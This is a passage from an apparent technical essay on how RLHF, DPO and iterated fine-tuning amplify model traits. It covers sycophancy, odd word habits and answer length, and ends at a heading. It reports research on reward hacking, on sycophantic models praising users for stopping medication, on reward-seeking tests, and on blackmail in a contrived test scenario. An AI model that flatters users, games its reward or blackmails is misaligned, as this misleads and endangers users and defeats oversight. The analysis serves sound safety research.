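The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when p is near 0% or 100%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model with firm knowledge, which almost never agrees with a false claim, is nearly immune to amplification. This is true of the change in percentage points but not of the relative change, because m₁ / m₀ multiplies the odds of a trait whether it is rare or common.

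When β is small, exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, and the formula reduces to

change in trait rate ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

So under light pressure, whether the trait becomes more or less common depends only on the sign of the reward gap. With a starting rate of 30%, β = 0.2 and a gap of 0.5, the approximation gives a new rate of 32.1%, as does the exact formula if the answers are otherwise alike. Over a whole set of prompts, the direction depends on the sign of the average of the right-hand side. Prompts with a trait rate near 50% count the most, and a prompt at 50% has about 25 times the weight of one at 1%.

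Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Let U be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer wins if its N − 1 rivals all score no higher, which has probability U^(N−1), and it could be any of the N draws. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by N × U^(N−1), and the same steps as before lead to

change = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

This result is exact even in practice, except for ties, and it depends only on how the answers rank, not on how far apart their scores are. With N = 2, a yes-or-no trait becomes more common exactly when a random answer with the trait outscores a random answer without it more than half the time.

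### How a few high scores can reverse the direction

Exponentiation gives very high scores a disproportionate influence. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which all agreeing answers score 1, while corrections usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. If one correction in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0, the average correction scores 0.05, so the reward gap is 0.95 in favour of agreement. A model that starts out agreeing half the time agrees 60% of the time at β = 0.5. The rate falls to 52% at β = 1 and to 3% at β = 2, because training shifts probability to the rare high-scoring corrections.

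The reversal can also go the other way. A reward model might dislike most flattery but give an extremely high score to one flattering answer in a hundred. Its average score for flattery would then look fine, and the fault would appear only under strong pressure. A small sample can also miss the fault, since 64 flattering answers would include no such answer 53% of the time.

Repeating the measurement during training helps because the effect of a little more pressure depends on the covariance between trait and reward under the current policy. In the example, excellent corrections make up 60% of all corrections by β = 1. The average correction then scores 3.0, compared with 1 for an agreeing answer, so anyone who measured the reward gap again would expect agreement to fall.

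### How raters' bias becomes a reward gap

A reward gap in favour of agreement can come from the raters who compared the answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that a rater picks the first over the second. Shapira and colleagues consider mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, and average the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices and the data are unlimited, this average equals the reward gap.

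A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive reward gap. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of the mixed pairs, and 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where the agreement is absurd. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the reward gap is −0.09 because the large negative gaps in the absurd pairs outweigh the small positive gaps in the others.

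Real choices never fit the formula perfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still positive if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. For example, when all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of 2 percentage points can reduce the gap by at most 0.22, so a bias of 0.4 would still leave a positive gap.

Evidence that raters have such a bias is mixed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices, and the researchers used the features to predict those choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, all else equal, but so was truthfulness in some versions of the analysis. No feature changed the probability of a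 choice by more than about 6 percentage points. An increase from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

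| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore a preference for agreeing with users who were right. The last column is closest to what the theory of sycophancy requires, and there even the sign differs between datasets. The comparisons also don't control for other differences between the answers, such as length and tone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that data with many valid claims may reward agreement for a good reason and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

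Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a user with a mistaken belief is likely to reject a correction. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings and Chatbot Arena's votes both come from people judging answers to their own prompts. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, but the three datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions. Having more people rate each answer may not remove this kind of bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that shared working conditions can bias raters in the same direction, so that quality checks based on agreement between raters miss the bias.

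### Compounding over several rounds

Suppose that a trait always adds δ points to an answer's score and that answers with and without it are otherwise alike. Then m₁ / m₀ = exp(β × δ), whatever the starting rate. If the next round uses the same reward and measures drift from the policy that the last round produced, it multiplies the odds by the same factor again. After k rounds,

odds = starting odds × exp(k × β × δ)

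*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) and *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) both derive that k such rounds are equivalent to one round with k times the pressure, as used in the earlier bulleted list example. The table starts from a trait rate of 0.1% and uses β × δ = 0.5.

| Rounds | Trait rate |
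|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 5 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 15 | 64% |

After one round, the trait appears in 16 answers out of 10,000 instead of 10, a change few people would notice. The fifth round alone adds almost half a percentage point, although the reward has not changed. At this pace, a fortyfold rise like the one in goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality would take seven or eight rounds.

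The calculation assumes that each round reaches the exact optimum, that the reward stays the same, and that each round continues from the last policy. In practice, training stops early and uses a finite network, and developers often collect new comparisons between rounds. Some developers also restart from the SFT model each round, an approach described in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Restarting discards everything learned in earlier rounds, including the accumulated habit. Continuing is riskier because later rounds may be unable to undo what earlier rounds taught, though the policy's answers may also become so uniform that further training has little effect.

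Repeated rounds are also only partly equivalent to a single round with a weaker penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found in its experiments that both produced the same learned reward, but the true quality of the answers was significantly higher after repeated rounds. Two policies can therefore earn the same reward and behave differently.

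Assuming a constant gap may cause the largest errors. Suppose that β × δ is 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half, so that the average is still 0.5. After five rounds the trait rate is 13% on the affected prompts and 6.5% overall, instead of 1.2%. A reward that favours a trait strongly in a few contexts can therefore amplify it more than one that favours it slightly everywhere, even when the average gap is the same. Experiments on repeated training are needed to see how closely real models follow the formula.

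### Tests on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on questions from SycophancyEval, a public benchmark by Sharma and colleagues. The questions came from existing tests, including 1,000 from the trivia set TriviaQA and 817 from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. In one format, the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, the user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and hesitantly guesses that it does. In the other format, the user challenges the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

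For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, half under an instruction to support the user's view and half under an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user's view scored higher on average. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

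This also means that the reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts. A reward model with no preference would score agreement higher on about half, so the result is evidence of frequent faults on particular prompts rather than a general preference for sycophancy. Some of the measured gap may also be due to style. The two instructions probably produced answers that differed in warmth and confidence as well as in agreement, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment.

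They next divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to ordinary answers from a different model, a version of Llama 3 after SFT. As N grew, sycophancy became more common on the prompts with a positive gap and less common on the others. The result matches the theory partly because the same reward model determined the gaps and selected the answers. But the gaps were measured on answers that other models had been instructed to write, and the test shows that these gaps also predict what happens to answers a model writes without such instructions.

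To examine the effect of actual training, they compared the same Llama model with a public version that had been through reinforcement learning, and found that the public version was more sycophantic. They had not trained that version on the rewards they measured, so its higher rate of sycophancy cannot be attributed to those reward gaps.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to a controlled training experiment. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a language model grading its answers by a written rubric. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they did one run with a rubric that emphasized the value and another with a rubric that emphasized its opposite. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two groups of runs grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and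 2.95 at step 1,000. By then, all 20 pairs differed in the expected direction.

Here a change in the reward did cause the change in behaviour, and the effect grew with training, as the formula implies. But the effect was small, with the emphasized rubrics ending at 39.9%, only 2 points above a neutral rubric, even though the researchers had picked values likely to encourage agreement. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions.

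A reward model's effect on sycophancy also depends on the starting policy. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. The selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often than that model's ordinary answers did. But the same kind of sycophancy increased when Claude 2 itself was trained against the reward model with reinforcement learning. The covariance formula allows for this because the two policies produce different answers, and a reward can rank agreement high among one set and low among the other. The prompts and training methods also differed, so this may not be the whole explanation.

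### The smallest correction to the reward

If a reward favours agreement with false claims, developers can subtract a penalty from the score of each answer that agrees. Shapira and colleagues ask for the smallest intervention that stops training from raising the trait rate. Among all policies that agree with the false claim no more often than the starting model, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that there is exactly one, and that training reaches it with the corrected reward r − λ for agreeing answers, where

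λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this is negative. The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−β × λ), which makes it equal to m₀, so the odds stay where they were. The correction leaves the ranking among agreeing answers unchanged, and the same goes for corrections, so training can still improve both.

If the reward gap is constant, the penalty λ equals δ. Otherwise it depends on β. In the earlier example with rare excellent corrections, λ is 0.79 at β = 0.5, 0.09 at β = 1 and zero at β = 2. A penalty set from the average gap of 0.95 would be too strong in all three cases, making the model disagree more than necessary. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief.

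They did not test the penalty. The nearest evidence is in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, where Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a probe's sycophancy score from the reward. They asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems and measured how much more favourable the feedback was when the user said they liked the poem than when they said they disliked it. As N rose to 32, choosing the best of N replies by the original reward widened this difference, while choosing by the corrected reward narrowed it. Papadatos and Freedman set the penalty's weight by a rule of thumb, so the experiment supports penalties in general but not the claim that the minimal penalty preserves more of what training is meant to teach.

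Any such penalty needs a detector of agreement, and a penalty for sycophancy also needs a way to identify false beliefs. Agreement is often implicit, for example when an answer mentions only the evidence on the user's side, and a policy trained against the penalty may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also does not remove sycophancy that the starting model already has. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that pretraining and SFT also contribute.

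### What developers can measure before training

Developers can use the formula before training to predict how much a reward will amplify a trait. They sample answers from the starting policy, score them with the reward they plan to use, label each answer for the trait and calculate m₁ / m₀ at the planned β. This ratio is the factor by which the trait's odds are predicted to change. Developers should score the answers with the combined reward, because signals that look harmless individually can favour a trait when combined, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-4o.

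This requires many answers when the trait is rare. At a rate of 0.1%, a developer would need about 64,000 answers to obtain 64 examples. Researchers can instead write examples of the trait or use matched pairs, as they have done to measure flattery in reward models, but they must then assume that the reward model scores these answers as it would score the policy's own.

Someone also has to name the trait before anyone can label answers for it. OpenAI could have named sycophancy in April 2025, when its guidelines already discouraged it. An automatic comparison of word frequencies could have caught the goblins, but it would miss a trait with no fixed wording, such as a habit of validating doubts.

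## Following a trait through repeated training

The covariance formula predicts that a trait will keep growing if the same reward favours it in every round. It predicts no growth in a model that only imitates its predecessor, because imitation involves no reward. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) examined both cases in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (an operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further). They planted a trait in a language model and trained a chain of successors, each on the outputs of the model before it. Under imitation, the trait usually persisted or faded. Traits grew reliably only when the models were trained with DPO and each continued from the previous model's weights.

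### Seven planted traits and three kinds of training

Two of the seven traits are merely odd: "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone, and "lucky", a superstitious optimism. The others are hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA, and a form of misalignment that produces reckless advice. When asked what to do with a work bonus, for example, the misaligned model recommends putting all of it into a single technology startup.

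Each chain starts with a seed model, which Roe and colleagues fine-tuned on a few examples of the trait written by another language model. In the first cycle, the seed model generates training data for its successor. In the second, that successor generates data for the next model, and so on.

Under SFT, each model learns to imitate its predecessor's answers to open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas. In synthetic document training, each model freely continues openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and its successor trains on the resulting texts. This is a small-scale stand-in for pretraining on a web that contains more and more machine-written text. In both cases, each cycle normally restarts from the original model, so the trait can pass on only through the data. Under DPO, the chosen answers come from the latest model and the rejected answers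 from the original one.

To measure a trait, Roe and colleagues put 12 questions to each model and used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to score every answer from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. They averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. For example, if the judge gives probabilities of 0.4 to a score of 75, 0.3 to 80 and 0.2 to 70, the answer receives 75.6. A run counts as amplification if the trait score is at least 15 points above the seed model's at cycle four or later. They chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the judge's scores.

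This threshold works better for conspicuous personas than for rare habits. Suppose answers with a trait score 100 and answers without it score 1. If the trait rate rises fortyfold, from 0.1% to 4%, the average score rises by only about 4 points, which would not count as amplification here. Mentions of goblins under the Nerdy personality grew by about the same factor.

### Imitation preserves a trait or loses it

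With synthetic documents, 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait. Five of these involved bliss, five NVIDIA and two misalignment. In the clearest cases, each model trained on only 30 documents from its predecessor. With 50 documents, the trait stayed steady or weakened.

SFT was just as sensitive to small changes. The lucky trait grew when the seed model was trained on 24 examples and each successor on 30 or 40, but with 26 seed examples, its score fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets made the outcome stable. With 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and with enough data the trait lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

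Chance in the choice of examples can explain part of this. Suppose half of a model's answers show a trait and each successor exactly reproduces the share in its training data. With 30 examples per cycle, random sampling typically moves the trait rate by about 9 percentage points in one cycle and 18 points after four. With 1,000 examples per cycle, the typical movement after four cycles is about 3 points. Some small runs would therefore cross a 15-point threshold even if training did not tend to strengthen any trait. But chance alone would raise the rate as often as lower it, and Roe and colleagues saw far more decay than growth. They describe imitation as lossy, meaning that each copy loses some of the trait.

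They also repeated runs in which the trait had grown under SFT. In half of the repetitions, they kept the original seed model and changed only the random numbers used in later cycles. In the other half, they also retrained the seed model. The table gives the number of repetitions in which the trait grew again.

| Trait | Same seed model | Retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
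| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The low totals are partly to be expected, because the runs were picked for having the largest increases and luck will have helped some of them. Hopelessness, however, grew again in more than half of the repetitions from the same seed model, so something about those models made growth likely.

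The last column mostly shows how hard it was to plant the trait, so it is weaker evidence against amplification than it appears. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples took the seed model from the lowest of the researchers' five target levels to the middle one, and two more examples took it past the highest. When so few examples make such a large difference, a retrained seed model often fails to pick up the trait at all, as Roe and colleagues point out, and its successors then have nothing to amplify.

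*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports a similar decline in a more extreme setting. The experimenters gave a model a fondness for owls and then trained ten generations on number sequences instead of text about owls. Traits can pass between related models through unrelated data like this, an effect called subliminal learning. The share of answers that expressed the trait fell from 56% in the first generation to 21% in the tenth, averaged over three separate chains. None of the original model's 300 answers expressed it, so ten rounds of imitation had weakened the trait but not removed it.

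### DPO: continuing or restarting

Traits often grew under DPO when each cycle started from the model produced by the previous one. The bliss and lucky traits rose steadily, in some runs until almost every answer was an extreme example. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose at all. The result held over a wide range of training settings. In the first cycles, trait scores were often very close to the original model's, so a preference too faint for the judge to detect could still grow into an obvious one.

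When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stayed the same. Roe and colleagues conclude that developers could prevent amplification by limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another.

The theory gives a less comfortable prediction. If the chosen and rejected answers differ only in how often a trait appears, let R be the odds of the trait in the latest model divided by its odds in the original. With unlimited data, the best-fitting reward gap is log R, and the exact solution gives

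restarting: new odds = original odds × R^β

continuing: new odds = latest odds × R^β

Roe and colleagues use values from 0.025 to 0.4 for β, the opposing penalty, which correspond to optimization pressures from 40 down to 2.5. At the lightest pressure, 2.5, if a trait's rate is 1% in the original model and 2% in the seed model, it would rise to about 6% in the next cycle and 45% in the one after, even with a restart.

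Nothing like this happened, presumably because the training stopped far short of the optimum. Each cycle in the main experiments made one pass over at most 160 preference pairs. Training this short changes a model only slightly, and the changes accumulate only if each cycle continues from the previous one instead of restarting from the same point. The only restarting setup that showed growth combined a large dataset with a learning rate that stayed high throughout, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle. Restarting may therefore protect less well in commercial training, which is much longer.

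Continuing from the last model is not enough by itself to amplify a trait. Roe and colleagues tried it with synthetic documents on one model and found no amplification. Under SFT, hopelessness followed much the same pattern whether or not training continued from the last model, with strong growth at a few dataset sizes and collapse at neighbouring ones. DPO also pushes the model away from the rejected answers. Traits still grew when those answers came from the model two cycles back, so they need not come from the original model.

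### Growth often damages the answers

In the SFT and document experiments, the models that gained a trait tended to become incoherent. One run reached nearly the maximum score for luckiness with answers that were mostly lucky emojis. Llama models with the hopelessness trait fell into loops of "I'm sorry, I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues regard this incoherence as a natural barrier, since nobody would release such a model.

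Sycophancy was an exception. The models stayed fluent while praising users for maxing out their credit cards or stopping their medication, though the praise settled into the template "You're not just X, you're Y".

DPO also did less damage. The judge's coherence scores usually stayed high as the trait grew, collapsing only under the most aggressive settings. For the lucky trait, Roe and colleagues also measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words at each point in an answer. It rose along with the trait at first, so the models were finding more varied ways to express the trait rather than repeating one phrase. But in the examples the researchers examined closely, average sentence length had collapsed by the fourth cycle, a change the coherence scores did not reveal. Blissful answers turned into strings of fragments such as "Let it roll in. Let it pass."

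### Why habits can still grow in commercial models

These results seem to conflict with what happened in ChatGPT, which mentioned goblins more often over several model versions. OpenAI blamed its reuse of rollouts as SFT data, but if imitation at best preserves a trait, reuse alone should not have caused the increase.

In the SFT experiments, every sampled answer went into the next training set, but developers usually filter such answers, often with a reward model. A filter that favours a habit raises its share of the data before the next model trains on it. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers show a habit and that these always score higher than answers without it. Keeping the better of two answers to each prompt raises the share to 19%, and a successor that imitates this set perfectly will start with the habit in 19% of its answers.

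Reinforcement learning between generations has a similar effect. Suppose it multiplies the odds of a rare habit by m each generation, and a share f of the next model's SFT examples are rollouts from the last one. If SFT reproduces the habit at the rate found in the data, the habit keeps growing whenever m × f is greater than 1. With m = 3 and half of the examples from rollouts, it grows by at least 50% per generation. With only a fifth from rollouts, and a rate of 0.1% in the remaining examples, it levels off at 0.6%. The habit can compound even if each generation starts from fresh weights, because it is passed on through the data. Imitation that preserves a habit and reward that amplifies it are therefore enough to produce a feedback loop like the one OpenAI described.

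The DPO experiments do include selection, but they always prefer the newer model's outputs, whatever these are like, and use no learned reward model. Roe and colleagues describe this as a stylized case in which users keep coming to prefer the latest model. The experiments show what can happen if people or a reward model consistently favour a trait, but not which traits they do favour, which is the most important question for a real reward. The loop also lacks anything that might counteract the trait, such as a reward for accuracy or raters who grow tired of it.

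The experiments were also small. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, each conversation consisted of a single question, and most training sets contained fewer than a few hundred examples. Amplification is still possible under plain imitation. Roe and colleagues note that earlier researchers found a political bias grew in GPT-2, a much older model, when they repeatedly trained it on political texts it had written.

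A trait can cause trouble even if it persists without growing. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three "hereditary traits" of Google's Gemini: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They traced the last two largely to the teacher model that wrote the SFT answers. For certain small sets of prompts, having another teacher write the answers removed the behaviour, but deleting the same prompts from the data did not. They do not know which features of the remaining examples carry the traits. Their seven hypotheses include subliminal learning and the possibility that some examples show a trait too mildly for a filter to catch.

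Their finding casts some doubt on OpenAI's filtering of creature words, because the remaining examples may still carry the habit. Training on answers from a teacher without the habit may work better than removing examples.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

Roe and colleagues could observe that a trait grew, but they did not divide the growth among its causes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which appeared on 3 December 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for doing this during reinforcement learning. Researchers at Apollo, an AI safety organisation, developed it with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They ask why some traits become more common and which training pressures are responsible.

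The framework describes these pressures quantitatively. Apollo Research argues that if developers can identify the pressure that makes a misaligned trait more common, they can change that part of the training instead of suppressing the behaviour afterwards. Its researchers also hope that measurements will help settle disputes that now rest on qualitative arguments. They report verifying the framework empirically across several reinforcement learning pipelines.

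An earlier piece, *Physics of RL*, gives an example of this kind of argument. It uses a toy model in which each rollout either is or is not "reward-seeking", meaning that the model being trained reasons explicitly about how to get a high reward. The author wanted to know whether such reasoning emerges only under peculiar training conditions or is predictable more generally, and acknowledged that the assumptions might be unrealistic.

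The covariance formula illustrates how to separate the pressures on a trait. For a small training step, the change in the trait rate is approximately β times the covariance between the trait and the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of several signals, this covariance is the sum of the trait's covariances with each weighted signal. Suppose that 10% of answers show a trait and that β is 0.1 for the step. After weighting, a personality signal favours the trait by 0.8 points, a correctness signal disfavours it by 0.1 and a brevity signal disfavours it by 0.2.

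| Signal | Weighted reward gap | Contribution to the trait rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | +0.8 | +0.72 |
| Correctness | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| Brevity | −0.2 | −0.18 |
| Total | +0.5 | +0.45 |

The penalty for drift also affects the trait rate. It is weak at first and grows as the rate moves away from the reference model's, until it balances the reward and the rate stops changing.

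This arithmetic assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer separately. But a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a reward applied to one kind of prompt can change behaviour on another, as OpenAI concluded about the Nerdy reward. A sum calculated only on the second kind of prompt would miss that effect. A large difference between the predicted and measured change therefore suggests transfer from other prompts or a cause outside the reward.

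Tests across several training pipelines are important because a result from one may not hold in another. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test for reward seekers, models that come to care about whatever produces their reward instead of the intended task. They took checkpoints from different stages of reinforcement learning and used synthetic documents to teach each one what would satisfy its grader and what would satisfy another authority, such as the law. They then tracked which of the two the model tried to satisfy. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce their finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear.

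### What to log at each checkpoint

To measure growth, a developer has to ask the same questions at every checkpoint. Zhong (2026) did this in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, a small project in which a model with 2 billion parameters graded its own answers during reinforcement learning. Every 50 steps, a checkpoint answered 62 questions kept out of the training data. There were 60 runs, 30 for each of two forms of the grading question. All started from the same model, and runs with the same form saw the same prompts in the same order. But they ended with very different personalities, including one loyal to a political party and another that wrote hyphenated nonsense. One training run is therefore a poor guide to what another will produce, and a company that can afford only one has to follow its traits as it proceeds.

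The fixed prompts should include ordinary questions as well as ones that invite the trait, because a habit can spread to them, as the goblins did. The judge model should also stay fixed, because a new version may score identical answers differently. Average sentence length is easy to record and would have revealed the damage that the coherence score missed in the DPO experiments.

Each trait rate needs an error bar, and rare traits require many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 700 answers from each checkpoint. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300, and detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.16%, the first step in the earlier example of compounding, takes about 57,000.

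These figures assume that the answers are independent, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* measured each chain's final trait rate using three answers to each of 20 prompts. In one chain the rate was 20%, with an interval of about 7% to 35% after allowing for the repeated prompts. Treating all 60 answers as independent would have given roughly 10% to 30%. The problem gets worse with more answers per prompt. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 answers spread over 20 prompts provide about as much information as 170 independent ones. Adding prompts is therefore usually better than adding more answers per prompt.

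Developers can measure some traits without sampling. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a measurement based on 50 fixed prompts, such as "What is your favorite animal?". At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would begin its answer with the target animal, summed over variants in capitalisation and spacing. The result is exact for those prompts and can reveal a change from 0.01% to 0.02%, which sampling would almost certainly miss. The method works only for traits that are recognisable from the opening words of an answer, so it suits overuse of a particular word better than flattery.

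A probe can give evidence of a trait that has become less visible in a model's answers. In the owl experiment, a probe's reading of the models' activations fell more slowly than the share of answers that expressed the trait. In one layer, the reading was still 0.575 relative to the teacher in the tenth generation. The models may have retained a preference they seldom expressed, although a probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies the trait. When a trait disappears from the answers, developers could use a probe to decide whether to keep testing for it.

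The log should also contain the reward gap for each signal and for the combined reward, calculated on answers from the current checkpoint. Much of the data already exists, because many reinforcement learning methods score several answers to each prompt. Zhong's runs used groups of 16. If 1% of answers show a trait, about 15% of such groups will contain at least one answer with it. Almost all of those groups will also contain answers without it, which allows a comparison on the same prompt. A surprising gap should be checked further with matched pairs.

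Finally, a developer needs a record of which model each round started from, which model the drift penalty used as its reference, and what share of the SFT data came from earlier models. Without this record, a developer could easily misread a flat trait rate. If the rate has stopped rising while the reward gap is still positive, the drift penalty may be the only thing keeping it from rising further. If so, using that checkpoint as the reference for the next round would make the rate start rising again.

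## Longer answers: separating bias from quality

Length is the unintended feature that researchers have studied most, and the easiest to log during training, since a program can simply count words. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better at its task. But a reward that favours length is not always wrong, because longer answers often give the reader more information.

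### How much of the reward came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came with longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was told to write both a better and a worse answer. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

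They then sorted the answers from before and after training by length into bins 20 tokens wide and calculated how much the reward had risen within each bin. The weighted average over the bins estimates the gain at equal length, which was 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

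In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. Even if the judges favored length, that can't fully explain these results. When the researchers picked the longest of eight SFT answers on WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens, but the judges preferred them only 48% of the time. They preferred the policy trained for length more often, though its answers averaged 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty prevented repetition, so the policy could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive.

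The reward model trained on WebGPT came to rely mainly on length, although people favoured longer answers only slightly. They chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2 points. Yet among eight answers to the same question, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The researchers found that the model learned little from most pairs and was confident mainly on those where length predicted the chosen answer.

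Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often gave mixed results. It worked well on Stack, where the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to the standard policy's much longer ones 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted only 52.6% of choices correctly, down from 61.5%, so it had learned almost nothing apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length barely fell.

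### What a longer answer adds

Another early study, *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), found that reward rose with length and called the correlation contrary to human intent, since length alone should not decide how helpful an answer is. But an accurate reward model would produce the same correlation if longer answers contained more useful facts. Singhal and colleagues' bins do not rule out this explanation either, because the gain they attribute to length includes the effects of any other changes that came with it. They concede that length may be legitimate to optimize when it comes with more information.

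Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer is proportional to a sum:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge would accept the answer regardless of its length, and it depends on properties such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy (roughly, how much of the answer the question leaves open), and it tends to grow with length.

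In a test meant to separate length from quality, GPT-4 answered 805 everyday requests in different styles and then judged each answer against an ordinary one. Repeating the same answer three times made it lose more often than it won. Answers that GPT-4 had padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. Answers written to cover the subject in detail won, and brief ones lost. GPT-4 therefore did not reward length alone, but it could still favor padding that looked like reasoning. When asked whether a tweet was offensive, one model wrote about 600 words, and GPT-4 preferred this response to a much shorter one that people liked better.

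People shared most of GPT-4's preferences. They chose the detailed answer over the ordinary one 61.6% of the time, and the brief answer over the ordinary one 10.8% of the time. When Hu and colleagues compared each answer with one of similar length, the rates were 56.0% and 29.6%. Much of the brief answers' disadvantage therefore came from being compared with longer answers.

Hu and colleagues also scored the three styles with ten public reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the brief ones the lowest, which the researchers present as evidence of length bias. But they also say that the detailed answers contained more information and that people preferred them, so an accurate reward model would be expected to produce the same ranking as a biased one.

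The split explains why length and quality go together, but a developer cannot use it to decide how much length to reward. Entropy counts information whether or not the reader needs it. Adding a history of poultry farming to instructions for boiling an egg increases their information, and the formula can account for the nuisance only by lowering desirability. Desirability then depends on length, and a developer can learn by how much only from the judge's verdict.

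### Short and long solutions to the same problem

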